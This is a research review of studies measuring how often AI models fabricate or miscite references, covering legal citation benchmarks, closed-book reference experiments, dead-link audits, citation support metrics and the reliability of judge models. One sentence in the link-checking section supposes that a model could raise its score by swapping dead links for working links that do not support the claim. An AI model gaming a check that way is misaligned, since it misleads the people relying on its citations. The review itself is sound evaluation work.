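Legal citations must be checked against different sources. American lawyers identify a court decision by the volume and page of a published series, so a citation can point to a real page but name the wrong case. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) built LePhantomCite, a benchmark of 1,300 short texts. They took 1,000 from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had AI assistants, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are models' statements of what a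 case decided. The errors are non-existent cases, mismatched case names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misrepresented rulings. Only the first two concern which case is cited, and checking for the others requires reading the decision.

GPT-5, working as an agent with access to legal databases and web search, found 84% of the errors, compared with 58% without these tools. But only 41% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, found only 63% of the errors, but 76% of its flags were correct. Some of the apparent false alarms were justified, because the checks also found more than ten citation errors that the lawyers themselves had made.

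When Liu and colleagues ran the models as agents in their own setup, all but the smallest found over 80% of the non-existent cases and mismatched names. This may overstate how well the models would detect real fabrications, because the team created the non-existent cases by inserting implausible volumes, series or page numbers, while a model that invents a case usually makes it look plausible.

Missing records caused many of the false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of court decisions, did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinated and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 did better because it confirmed 40 of the citations through other searches and left 33 undecided. Commercial databases hold many of the records that CourtListener lacks, but they charge for access. Liu and colleagues therefore expect checkers that rely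 on free sources to keep making such errors even as the models improve.

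## Experiments that ask for references with search turned off

The most direct way to measure fabricated citations is to ask a model for references and look each one up. Researchers choose topics, send the same request for each and count how many of the cited works exist. They should repeat each request, because a model can give different references each time. With search turned off, the result depends on what the model has retained from training and how readily it reports that it has no reference to give. These experiments can therefore test the predictions that models fabricate more references on obscure topics and for recent work.

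*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) reports an early experiment from April 2023, when ChatGPT normally answered without searching the web. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short papers, each citing at least five scholarly sources, on 42 topics typical of first-year university essays, such as the purpose of Stonehenge and the health effects of e-cigarettes. They searched for all 636 cited works by hand and counted a work as real if they found a close match for both title and authors.

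GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. GPT-4 cited almost twice as many works, so the number of fabricated references per paper fell less steeply than the rate, from about 2.9 to 1.8. Among references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had wrong details. These errors were more common in volume, issue and page numbers (34% and 13%) than in titles (6% and 3%), which fits the idea that a model can reproduce a title and guess the rest.

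### Two large experiments

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models to list 10, 20 or 30 references at a time in each of 40 fields of computer science. The share of references that the verifier rejected ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. Half of the requests ran with a search option on, so these rates combine results with and without search. The following table separates the two for eight of the models.

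| Model | Invalid references, search off | Invalid references, search on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.7% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 42.5% | 59.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.2% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.3% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 95.3% | 94.6% |

For nine of the 13 models, the option changed the rate by less than one percentage point. This is poor evidence about search because Xu and colleagues had doubts about the setting. They switched on step-by-step reasoning at the same time, so GPT-5's worse result could have come from either change.

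The prompt encouraged fabrication. It told each model "You MUST provide exactly" the given number of references, and it prohibited apologies or any text besides the list. If a model had refused in words, the researchers would have recorded a formatting error and excluded the answer from the rate. The experiment therefore measures how well a model can fill a list when it has no acceptable way to abstain. Xu and colleagues call their rates a controlled baseline, not an estimate of rates in everyday use.

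Naser tested ten models without search on 101 topics from structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The share of hallucinated references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Naser also reports rates of 74.1% for requests for recent work and 55.0% for requests for the most influential papers. These two rates can't cover the whole dataset, because both are higher than its overall rate of 41.7%.

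The prompts in Naser's appendix suggest an explanation. Some asked the models to recall papers freely, while others asked them to pick five from a list that Naser supplied. The papers on the list should exist, so these answers lower the overall rate. The rates of 74.1% and 55.0% most likely describe free recall alone, although Naser doesn't say so.

The published counts support this reading. They imply about 6,060 requests to pick from a list, which would produce up to 30,300 of the 69,557 references. If all of those references were real, the hallucination rate for free recall would be as high as 74%. These figures all use Naser's strict cut-off, so they are more useful for comparisons than for estimating how much the models fabricate.

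The ranking is also less reliable because each model could copy up to 3,030 references from the supplied lists. GPT-5 mini gave only 3,555 references in total, so it may have copied most of those. Llama 4 Scout gave 8,952, so it could have copied at most about a third. GPT-5 mini's 11.4% rate is therefore a poor measure of how often it fabricates references from memory.

### Obscure topics

GPT-4o fabricated references far more often on less familiar topics in a small experiment by Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), reported in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. In June 2025, they asked it for a general and a specialised literature review on each of three mental disorders. It fabricated 6% of its references on major depression (4 of 68), 28% on binge eating disorder (17 of 60) and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder (14 of 48), the least researched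 of the three.

References to real works also contained errors more often on the least familiar topic, body dysmorphic disorder, where 29% were entirely correct, compared with 64% for depression. The fabricated references often looked convincing. GPT-4o gave 33 of them a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, and 21 of these DOIs led to real but unrelated articles.

Narrower questions had a less consistent effect. For binge eating disorder, GPT-4o fabricated 46% of the references in the specialised review of digital treatments and 17% in the general review. For body dysmorphic disorder, the rate was lower in the specialised review (24%) than in the general one (32%).

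The experiment has only six outputs, one for each request. References in the same review aren't independent, because a model that starts on a poorly remembered subtopic may fabricate several in a row. The researchers' significance tests treat each reference as a separate observation, so they overstate how certain the result is. The researchers also don't say whether GPT-4o could search.

Results also differed between fields in the larger experiments. In Xu and colleagues' test, the average rate of invalid references ranged from 29% in computational linguistics to 80% in research on digital libraries. Part of this range may come from the prompts, which asked for references related to an example paper from each field. In networking, where 73% of references were invalid, the real title that models gave most often was a narrow study of traffic in satellite networks. That was probably the example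 paper, and listing works related to a famous paper would have been easier.

Grok 4 Fast's results suggest that the example could matter a lot. All of its references in artificial intelligence were invalid, even though models are strong in this field. The researchers found that Grok had assembled most of them from parts of the example papers.

Naser's rates ranged from 26.6% in AI to 50.1% in structural engineering, though gaps in database coverage may explain part of this. Linardon and colleagues avoided that problem by searching several databases and journal archives by hand. Their experiment is small but provides the cleanest evidence here that models fabricate references more often on obscure topics.

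### Recent work

The share of invalid references in Xu and colleagues' collection rose from 28% for those dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. The models were released between December 2024 and September 2025, so their training data contained few papers from 2025, and a model that had to fill a list was bound to invent most of its 2025 references.

However, the models chose these dates themselves, so the pattern could also arise if a model tends to put a recent year on the references it invents. Researchers have to vary the request to find out whether asking for recent work leads to more fabrication.

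Naser asked ten models for either the most important papers on a topic or the most significant advances from 2020 to 2025. All ten had a higher hallucination rate when asked for recent advances, with a gap of 12 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 24 for Llama 4 Scout.

The verifier may have widened the gap, since it deducts points for a mismatched year and many recent papers have different years for their preprint and journal versions. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its direction, which was the same for every model, as the theory predicts.

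### Larger and newer models

The models Naser tested include pairs from the same developer, which allows comparisons by size and generation. The table gives the rates at Naser's strict cut-off (80 points) and looser cut-off (65 points). The rate at the looser cut-off is closer to a fabrication rate.

| Model | References given | Hallucinated, strict cut-off | Hallucinated, looser cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
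| GPT-4o mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |

The larger model did better in both pairs from the same generation, with Maverick beating Scout and GPT-5 mini beating GPT-5 nano. The Llama pair is the stronger evidence because the two models gave similar numbers of references, so copying from the supplied lists should have affected them about equally. A larger model can store more details about more papers, which fits Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that limited capacity causes some invented references.

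Newer models were not always better. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini appears to be much better than GPT-4o mini, but it gave less than half as many references, so much of the improvement could come from copying.

Claude Haiku 4.5, however, did worse than Haiku 3.5 at both cut-offs. Copying can't easily explain this, because Haiku 4.5 gave fewer references, so copied ones should have made up a larger share and lowered its rate. Naser suggests that Anthropic may have changed the training data, trained the model to be cautious in a way that didn't carry over to citations, or never tested this skill. The experiment can't show which, if any, is right.

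A model's general ability is also a poor predictor of whether its references are valid. With search off, DeepSeek V3.1 gave about a third as many invalid references as GPT-5 and a quarter as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro, both leading models in 2025.

### Whether the request causes the fabrication

Naser concludes that citation hallucination is "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic", based on a control condition in which the models explained the same topics without being asked for references. None of their 3,030 answers contained a formal citation.

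But the control prompt told the models not to cite specific papers, authors or references, so the result shows only that they followed this instruction. It doesn't show what they do when nobody mentions citations. *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information* suggests that this varies between assistants. Gemini consistently gave references in its answers about cancer operations, apparently without being asked, and all of them were legitimate. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok gave none.

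Even a neutral control would not support the conclusion. A model that lists no references can't list a false one, so the control shows when references appear but not why so many of the requested ones are false. In Naser's data, the rate of false references varied with the field, the date range and the model, which suggests that it depends on what each model has retained as well as on the request.

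The wording of a request could still matter if it affects how easily a model can abstain. Naser told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight. A better experiment would keep the topics fixed and compare requiring a set number of references with allowing fewer.

Repeated requests offer another way to separate knowledge from guessing. Xu and colleagues calculated a stability score for each model:

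stability = 1 − (number of different titles)/(total number of references).

GPT-5 scored 0.51 for real works and 0.04 for invalid ones, meaning that 100 real references from repeated runs contained about 49 different titles, while 100 invalid ones contained about 96. The real works that recurred most were famous, such as the paper on U-Net, a widely used method for analysing images.

Naser found a similar pattern. Titles that a model gave in only one of three runs matched a real work 29% of the time, compared with 89% for titles that appeared in at least two runs. Titles given by three or more models matched 96% of the time. If these figures include papers from the supplied lists, they overstate the benefit, because every model saw the same lists. Repetition is still an easy first check for someone without access to a database, but it favours well-known papers, so a user who kept only recurring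 references would lose many real works on obscure subjects.

### Court decisions

Legal citations are a harder test of memory because they consist largely of numbers. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) contains 23,646 test items built from 1,000 American court opinions. Most of its main results concern citations that models produce from memory, whereas LePhantomCite tests whether models can find errors with the help of legal databases. Chen and colleagues tested 21 models without search, including at least ten small open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size).

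In the main task, a model reads a question such as a lawyer might ask and has to name the cases that the court cited in the original opinion. One question concerns a passenger in New Jersey whose car the police searched without a warrant, and the answer key has more than a dozen citations. The score, called F1, combines precision (P), the share of the model's citations that are in the key, with recall (R), the share of the key that the model found:

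F1 = 100 × 2PR/(P + R).

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 6.8 out of 100. It also came first, with 6.4, in a variant that gives the model some of the citations and asks for the rest.

These scores show that models rarely reproduce a court's own list, not how often they fabricate cases. A lawyer might reasonably cite real, relevant cases that the court didn't mention, but these count as errors in the scoring. The models also had a limit of 400 tokens, roughly 300 words, which restricted how much of a long list they could give.

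The benchmark's "misleading answer rate" has the same problem. It is the share of answers scoring 40 or less that name a specific case or citation, and it was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models. If a court cited 20 cases and a model names five of them and no others, its precision is 100% and its recall is 25%. It therefore scores 40, and the answer counts as misleading. Typical scores are near zero, so answers like this can't explain most of the result, but the rate still doesn't show how many of the cases the models named were invented.

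Chen and colleagues also conclude that models are better at checking citations than at producing them, but the scoring makes this look more certain than it is. In the task on finding citation errors, a model that called every citation wrong and never supplied the right one would score 40 out of 100, and 16 of the 21 models scored between 41 and 47. SaulLM-54B, a model trained on legal texts, scored 76 on that task but only about 4 on both tasks that required recalling citations.

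The study's most useful evidence on the theory of guessing comes from a test in which the researchers gave three open models the same questions with and without an instruction not to guess when uncertain of a citation. With the instruction, the rate of misleading answers fell from 100% to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 90% to 70% for Qwen3-14B, but only from 100% to 98% for Mistral 7B. The rates fell because the models declined to answer more often, not because they produced more correct citations. All three models are small, so larger ones may respond differently.

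### Medical questions and newer products

For a 2026 study in *BMJ Open*, researchers put 50 questions to each of five consumer chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek) in February 2025 and asked for scientific references, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. They wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. No chatbot gave a fully accurate reference list, and the references were 40% complete on average, according to pharmacy.biz's *Chatbots provide inaccurate, incomplete medical information*.

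A real reference with missing details also lowers the completeness score, so the score doesn't directly measure whether references exist. The widely reported finding that half of the answers were problematic concerns the medical content, not the references. It is also unclear whether the chatbots searched the web. LBC's *AI chatbots often ‘hallucinate’ and give inaccurate medical information, study says* quotes the researchers' conclusion that chatbots "by default" don't access real-time data, but several of these products could already search the web at the time. The study is therefore weak evidence about answers produced with or without search.

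A later test, *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, asked the default version of ChatGPT-5 for references on questions from orthopaedic guidelines. ChatGPT fabricated 195 of 2,736 references (7.1%), and fewer than half of all references were correct in every detail. McCavitt and colleagues had earlier found a fabrication rate of 7.9% for ChatGPT-4o mini, but they used different guidelines, prompts and browsing conditions, so the two rates don't show whether ChatGPT improved.

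The 7.1% rate is far below the 42.5% that Xu and colleagues measured for GPT-5 with search off. The subject, the request and the verifier all differed, and the consumer product may have searched the web. A reader can't tell from the two rates how much each of these contributed to the gap.

None of these experiments tested current flagship models, such as Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5, which were among the leaders on AA-Omniscience in October 2026. Naser left out the largest models available at the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, and the newest model Xu and colleagues tested dates from September 2025. The current flagships give more correct answers and fewer wrong ones to short questions, so they may well fabricate fewer references too, but the result for Claude Haiku 4.5 is a reason to test this rather than assume it.

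## Tests of the links and sources cited when search is on

An assistant that searches the web usually links to its sources, so a tester can check whether each cited page exists and whether it supports the claim. A program can usually check that a page exists by requesting it, but a person or a judge model has to read the page and compare it with the claim. An assistant can score well on the first check while often citing pages that don't support its claims.

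### Whether the links work

Rao and colleagues checked links from two deep research agents and eight search-augmented models that had answered the questions in DRBench, a set of 100 research tasks in Chinese and English. The paper's abstract gives a figure of 53,090 links, but the counts for these ten systems add up to 23,269. The larger figure probably includes systems that the researchers left out of their analysis.

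Their program requests each link and counts it as dead if the site returns an error or the connection fails. It doesn't count error 403, which means the site refused access, because many academic publishers block automated visitors. The program then uses the Wayback Machine to sort the dead links into stale ones, which the archive has saved, and fabricated ones, which it hasn't.

| System | Links | Not loading | Fabricated | Stale |
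|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
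| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Between 5% and 18% of the links didn't load, and between 3% and 13% counted as fabricated. These rates are lower than most of the closed-book rates for references, but the models and the units differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of search. SourceCheckup, a test of medical citations by Wu and colleagues (2025), compared models with and without search more directly. Rao and colleagues report that models without search gave valid links 40% to 70% of the time, while models with search did not invent links. The DRBench results suggest that the finding about models with search doesn't hold for all systems and subjects.

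Four OpenAI models cited about 109 dead links in total, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Rao and colleagues think these models may have written addresses that didn't come from their search results. Finding exactly zero archived copies could also have a technical cause. For example, if a system adds a tracking code to the end of each address, the address may no longer match the archived copy.

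### What the archive misses

The fabrication rates depend on how much of the web the archive has saved. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 links are dead, 40 because they were fabricated and 60 because the pages were removed. If the archive has copies of only 45 of the removed pages, the program will count the other 15 as fabricated too, and report a rate of 5.5% instead of 4%. The archive's coverage is also uneven, so a system that cites obscure pages could get a higher rate than one that cites famous sites, even if neither invents anything.

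Rao and colleagues nevertheless call their rates "conservative lower bounds". They accept that missing archive records inflate the fabricated count, but argue that other choices, such as leaving out links that returned error 403, lower it more. Their checks don't support this argument. When they opened 383 of those links in a real browser, 99.7% led to sites that were still running, so leaving them out hid almost no dead links.

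The main test also counted failed connections as dead links. In the same check, 52% of the failed connections turned out to be working or merely blocked pages, so counting them as dead raises the rates. Other errors lower the rates. For instance, a site may show a general page for any address, which makes an invented link appear to work. The published rates could therefore be too high or too low.

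### Whether deep research agents fabricate more

Rao and colleagues also pooled the results by type of system. They classed 10.7% of the links from the deep research agents as fabricated, compared with 4.8% of those from the search-augmented models. They suggest that errors may build up over many rounds of searching and writing.

But the comparison included only two agents, and Google's supplied 73% of the links. Google's agent fabricated 13.3% of its links. OpenAI's fabricated 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight search-augmented models. Google's agent fabricated more links than Google's search-augmented models, while OpenAI's agent fabricated fewer than OpenAI's. The pooled gap between agents and search-augmented models therefore mostly reflects Google's agent.

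### Differences between fields

To compare subject areas, Rao and colleagues used ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. They collected 168,021 links from three search-augmented models. The share of links that didn't load was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Across the three models, the rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. The differences between fields were larger for individual models. Claude's rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, where GPT-5.1's was 7.1% and Gemini's was 5.3%. Medical sites often move or remove pages when guidelines change, which may explain part of this.

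These rates measure dead links, not fabrication. The researchers took the links from the search tools' results rather than from the models' answers, so the collection probably includes pages that the models never cited. A model can't have invented a link that its search tool supplied, so the differences between fields are better evidence of old pages in search indexes than of the models' honesty or memory.

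### Letting the model check its own links

Dead links are easy to detect, so a system could remove them before the user sees the answer. Rao and colleagues gave three models a program called urlhealth, which checks a link and looks it up in the archive. The models then used it to correct their answers to 435 of the ExpertQA questions. The share of links that didn't load fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers still failed.

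The true rates after correction are probably higher. The program could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because a site blocked it. When the researchers opened a sample of unclassified links from the original answers in a browser, 11% were dead. If the same share of unclassified links is dead after correction, they would add roughly one to two percentage points to each model's rate.

Such a program also can't check whether a page is relevant. A model could improve its score by replacing a dead link with a working link to a page that doesn't support the claim.

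### Whether the details of a reference are correct

Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a complete entry for each in BibTeX, a common file format for references. Because each request names a real paper, the test mainly measures corrupted citations.

The models rarely invented details. Of the details scored, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly correct, 1.8% were fabricated and 1.0% belonged to another work or to a different version of the paper.

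The models got 92.7% of the details right for highly cited papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Accuracy fell most for page numbers, from 93% for highly cited papers to 41% for recent ones. Gemini got 83% of the details right for recent papers, while GPT-5 got 57% and Claude 55%.

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. The gap between famous and recent papers fits this explanation, but recent papers are also harder to find because search engines take time to index them. This matters in one of the study's own results, where GPT-5 got 60% of the details right for AI papers from 2025 but only 35% for those from 2026, even though both groups appeared after its stated knowledge cutoff of October 2024.

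In a second experiment, the models wrote an entry and then revised it against data from publishers and bibliographic databases. The revision raised the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%.

### Measuring support: citation precision and recall

To measure support, researchers usually divide an answer into claims and calculate two rates, citation recall and citation precision:

recall = (claims fully supported by their cited sources) / (all claims that need a citation)

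precision = (citations that support their claim) / (all citations).

Suppose an answer about the invented town of Port Halvery makes five claims that need a citation and gives six citations.

| Claim | Sources cited | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The harbour flooded in 2018 | Flooding study | Full |
| The flood damaged 40 homes | Flooding study, tourist brochure | The study supports it, the brochure doesn't |
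| House prices then fell | Flooding study | None |
| The council raised the sea wall | None | None |
| Repairs took two years and cost £3 million | Council minutes, newspaper report | One gives the time, the other the cost |

The sources fully support three of the five claims, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations support at least part of their claim, so precision is 67%. If each citation had to support its whole claim on its own, precision would be 33%. Researchers need both rates, because an answer that cited a source only for the first claim would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%.

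Gao and colleagues applied measures of this kind in ALCE, a 2023 benchmark for answers with citations. They found that on one of its question sets, even the best models' answers lacked complete support from the cited sources about half of the time. In a 2023 audit of four AI search engines by Nelson Liu, Zhang and Liang, the cited sources fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences.

Testers also have to decide how to count dead links. DRBench's own measure of whether cited pages support the claims gave OpenAI's agent 78%, but Rao and colleagues point out that this measure assumes the pages can be retrieved. If the measure left out the 10.1% of the agent's links that didn't load, only about 70% of all the agent's links both worked and supported the claim.

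### Real papers that don't support the claim

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) tested three models on unsolved biomedical questions, which they answered with the help of ten research databases. In one answer, an AI agent wrote that a Covid vaccine was about 91% effective and cited a paper by its number in PubMed, a database of medical research. The number belonged to a real eye study that doesn't mention a vaccine.

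GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 gave 4,863 citations, of which only about 35 (0.7%) had an identifier that didn't exist. GLM-5.1 was the exception, inventing about 15% of its identifiers, mostly clinical trial registration numbers. A first check had produced an overall rate more than ten times too high because it counted temporary database errors as missing records.

A judge model then read the titles and abstracts of 4,649 real sources and found that 15.9% did not support the claims they were cited for. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, put the share at 10.6%. The first judge rejected 13.1% of DeepSeek-V4's real citations, 20.2% of Qwen3.6's and 56.7% of GLM-5.1's, although GLM-5.1 had only 97. The overall rate mainly reflects DeepSeek-V4, which supplied most of the citations. The unweighted average of the three models' rates is 30%.

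The treatment of partial support matters even more. The first judge found full support for 37.4% of the real citations and partial support for 46.7%. Precision is therefore 84% if partial support counts and 37% if it doesn't. (Another passage in the paper gives 28.1% for partial support, so the lower figure is uncertain.)

The 15.9% also combines two kinds of error. In the vaccine example, the agent gave a roughly correct efficacy figure and named the right trial but got its identifier wrong. That is closer to a corrupted citation than an unsupported claim, because a reader could still find the evidence by looking up the trial by name. In other cases, there may be no such source.

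*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models as deep research agents. It also found that their links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but the claims often didn't match what the pages said. When the agents searched more, accuracy fell, while the share of working and relevant links stayed stable.

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 800 runs in which agents carried out whole research projects. In 19.0% of the runs, a judge recorded citations that didn't support the sentences they were attached to. This per-run rate looks surprisingly low beside Jeong's rate of 15.9% per citation. If each citation had an independent 15.9% chance of lacking support, 82% of reports with ten citations would contain at least one such error. The judge may have recorded only the clearest cases.

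Even a citation that supports its claim may not show where the claim came from. A model can write a sentence from memory and then attach a page that happens to agree with it. Rao and colleagues cite work by Wallat and colleagues (2024), who found that up to 57% of citations in one setting were added this way. The reader can still use such a citation to verify the sentence.

### Where citation errors arise inside an agent

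A deep research agent is often a group of AI agents with different jobs. Searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator puts together the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced citation errors through three open-source systems of this kind: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit.

The team had complete logs, so it could compare each link with the list of pages the system had retrieved and discard the invented links. This test doesn't rely on web archives, which have gaps, but outsiders can't use it on a commercial product whose logs aren't public.

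A judge model traced each unsupported sentence in the final report back through the system. It first checked whether the orchestrator's input supported the sentence, whether that input had citations and whether the orchestrator had passed on the necessary ones. If any check failed, the judge attributed the error to the orchestrator. If all three passed, it repeated them for the agent that had supplied the material, and so on back until it found an error or reached the original web page.

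On 20 questions from DRBench, citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The method traced 84.7% of AI-Q's errors to the orchestrator. About 31% of all its errors were statements that the agent's input didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of web pages. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, often attached an invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

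The 84.7% figure partly reflects the rule for attributing errors. AI-Q's researchers made mistakes in 71% of their sampled sentences, compared with 31% for the orchestrator. But if a researcher leaves out a citation and the orchestrator uses the note anyway, the rule attributes the error to the orchestrator. The figure therefore shows where the system could have stopped an error, which isn't always where the error began.

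Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q. In one, they told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. In the other, they replaced the researchers' notes with excerpts from the original pages. Each change raised recall from about 65% to 70%. Precision rose from 88% to 91% with the instruction and to 94% with the excerpts. The test had only 50 questions and the standard errors for recall were three to four percentage points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

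### How reliable judge models are

Most of these support rates come from judge models, whose agreement with people varies widely. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges each agreed with a human annotator on 90% to 95% of 101 claims. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims and agreed with the judge only 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim. Some of the disagreement came from one system's claims, which were hard to interpret. Without them, agreement rose to 81%.

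A high percentage can be misleading when most citations are sound, because two raters who accept nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two raters each accept 85% of citations, they will agree on 74.5% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

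*Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures in search-augmented models, reports kappas of 0.79 to 0.88 between its judge and the majority view of three people. Hirsch and colleagues report a kappa of 0.62 on 50 sentences for the harder task of naming the type of error. In Jeong's test, the two judge models agreed with each other at 0.76, but a preliminary check by non-experts gave kappas of only 0.29 and 0.51.

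Judges can therefore agree with each other more than with people, so a second judge can't replace human labels. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) similarly argues against majority votes among judges, because each judge has its own threshold for support and averaging the thresholds doesn't show which is right.

In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), some people labelled citations from scratch, while others first saw the label from GPT-4o, the AI judge. People who see the judge's label may be inclined to accept it, which would make the judge look more reliable.

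AI judges can agree more closely with human experts when they have access to the evidence. Fei and colleagues compared a single model, which read only the transcript of a run, with an agent that could also open the code, data and logs. Across all types of research failure, the agent reached a kappa of 0.75 with human experts, and the single model reached 0.53.

Judges don't all err in the same direction. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, the judge was more lenient than the researchers in 85% of their disagreements about full support. But GPT-5.2, one of the judges in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, rejected 12 claims that an annotator had accepted. In Jeong's check, the judge also flagged more citations than the non-experts did.

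The judge's errors could make Jeong's measured rate too low or too high. The corrected rate is (m − r)/(d − r), where m is the measured rate, d is the share of unsupported citations the judge catches, and r is the share of sound citations it wrongly flags. If the judge caught 60% of unsupported citations and wrongly flagged 2% of sound ones, the measured 15.9% would correspond to a true rate of 24%. If it caught 90% and wrongly flagged 10%, the true rate would be 7%. Jeong plans a comparison with medical experts, which could show where in this range the rate lies.

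## Question sets about recent facts, with and without search

An answer can cite a real page that supports it and still be wrong if the page is out of date. Researchers catch such errors by asking questions about recent events and checking the responses against an answer key. If they ask the same questions with search on and off, the difference in accuracy shows how much search helps. The comparison works only if the model can't already know or guess the answers, and if the key is still correct on the day of the test.

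RealTime QA, which Kasai and colleagues started in 2022, took new questions every week from news quizzes such as CNN's, but each release had only about ten. FreshQA, by Vu and colleagues (2024), has 600 fixed questions whose answers can change. SealQA (2025) also has fixed questions, but its writers revised each one until leading models consistently failed it.

Fixed questions get easier as models' training cutoffs move forward. In *LIVENEWSBENCH*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) gave FreshQA to several models with search off. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 74% of all questions and 47% of those about fast-changing facts. A tester who ran Gemini only with search on would credit search with many answers the model could give without it.

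### Drawing questions from the news

Zhang and colleagues write new questions for each release of LiveNewsBench, starting from Wikipedia's list of current events. For each event, a program collects articles published by about 100 news outlets from three days before the event to eleven days after it. A model then removes irrelevant articles, leaving about five per event.

GPT-5.1 then writes a question that requires facts from more than one article. Its instructions rule out questions answerable from knowledge available before January 2025 and questions whose answers may change later.

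Each question must pass two automatic filters. First, GPT-5.1 answers the question again from the articles, and the program discards the question if the new answer differs from the original. GPT-5.1 then checks the question against a reworded version of the rules. Because one model writes and checks everything, a mistake it makes consistently will pass. The researchers chose this arrangement because other models often failed to work out the answers and would have removed the hardest questions.

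One of the researchers then reviewed the surviving questions, rejected about 15% of them and stopped after accepting 200. An outside researcher reviewed 100 of these decisions and agreed with 92% of them.

The first release tests models on events from November and December 2025, and the team plans to replace the questions every quarter. The release cost about $700, so money is not the main obstacle to keeping such a test up to date.

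The following table gives accuracy on the 200 hand-checked questions. With search on, each model could make at most five searches and open at most five pages.

| Model | Search off | Search on | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% | 74.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% | 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% | 40.0 |
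| Qwen3 8B | 3.5% | 49.5% | 46.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14.0% | 48.0% | 34.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0% | 27.0% | 17.0 |

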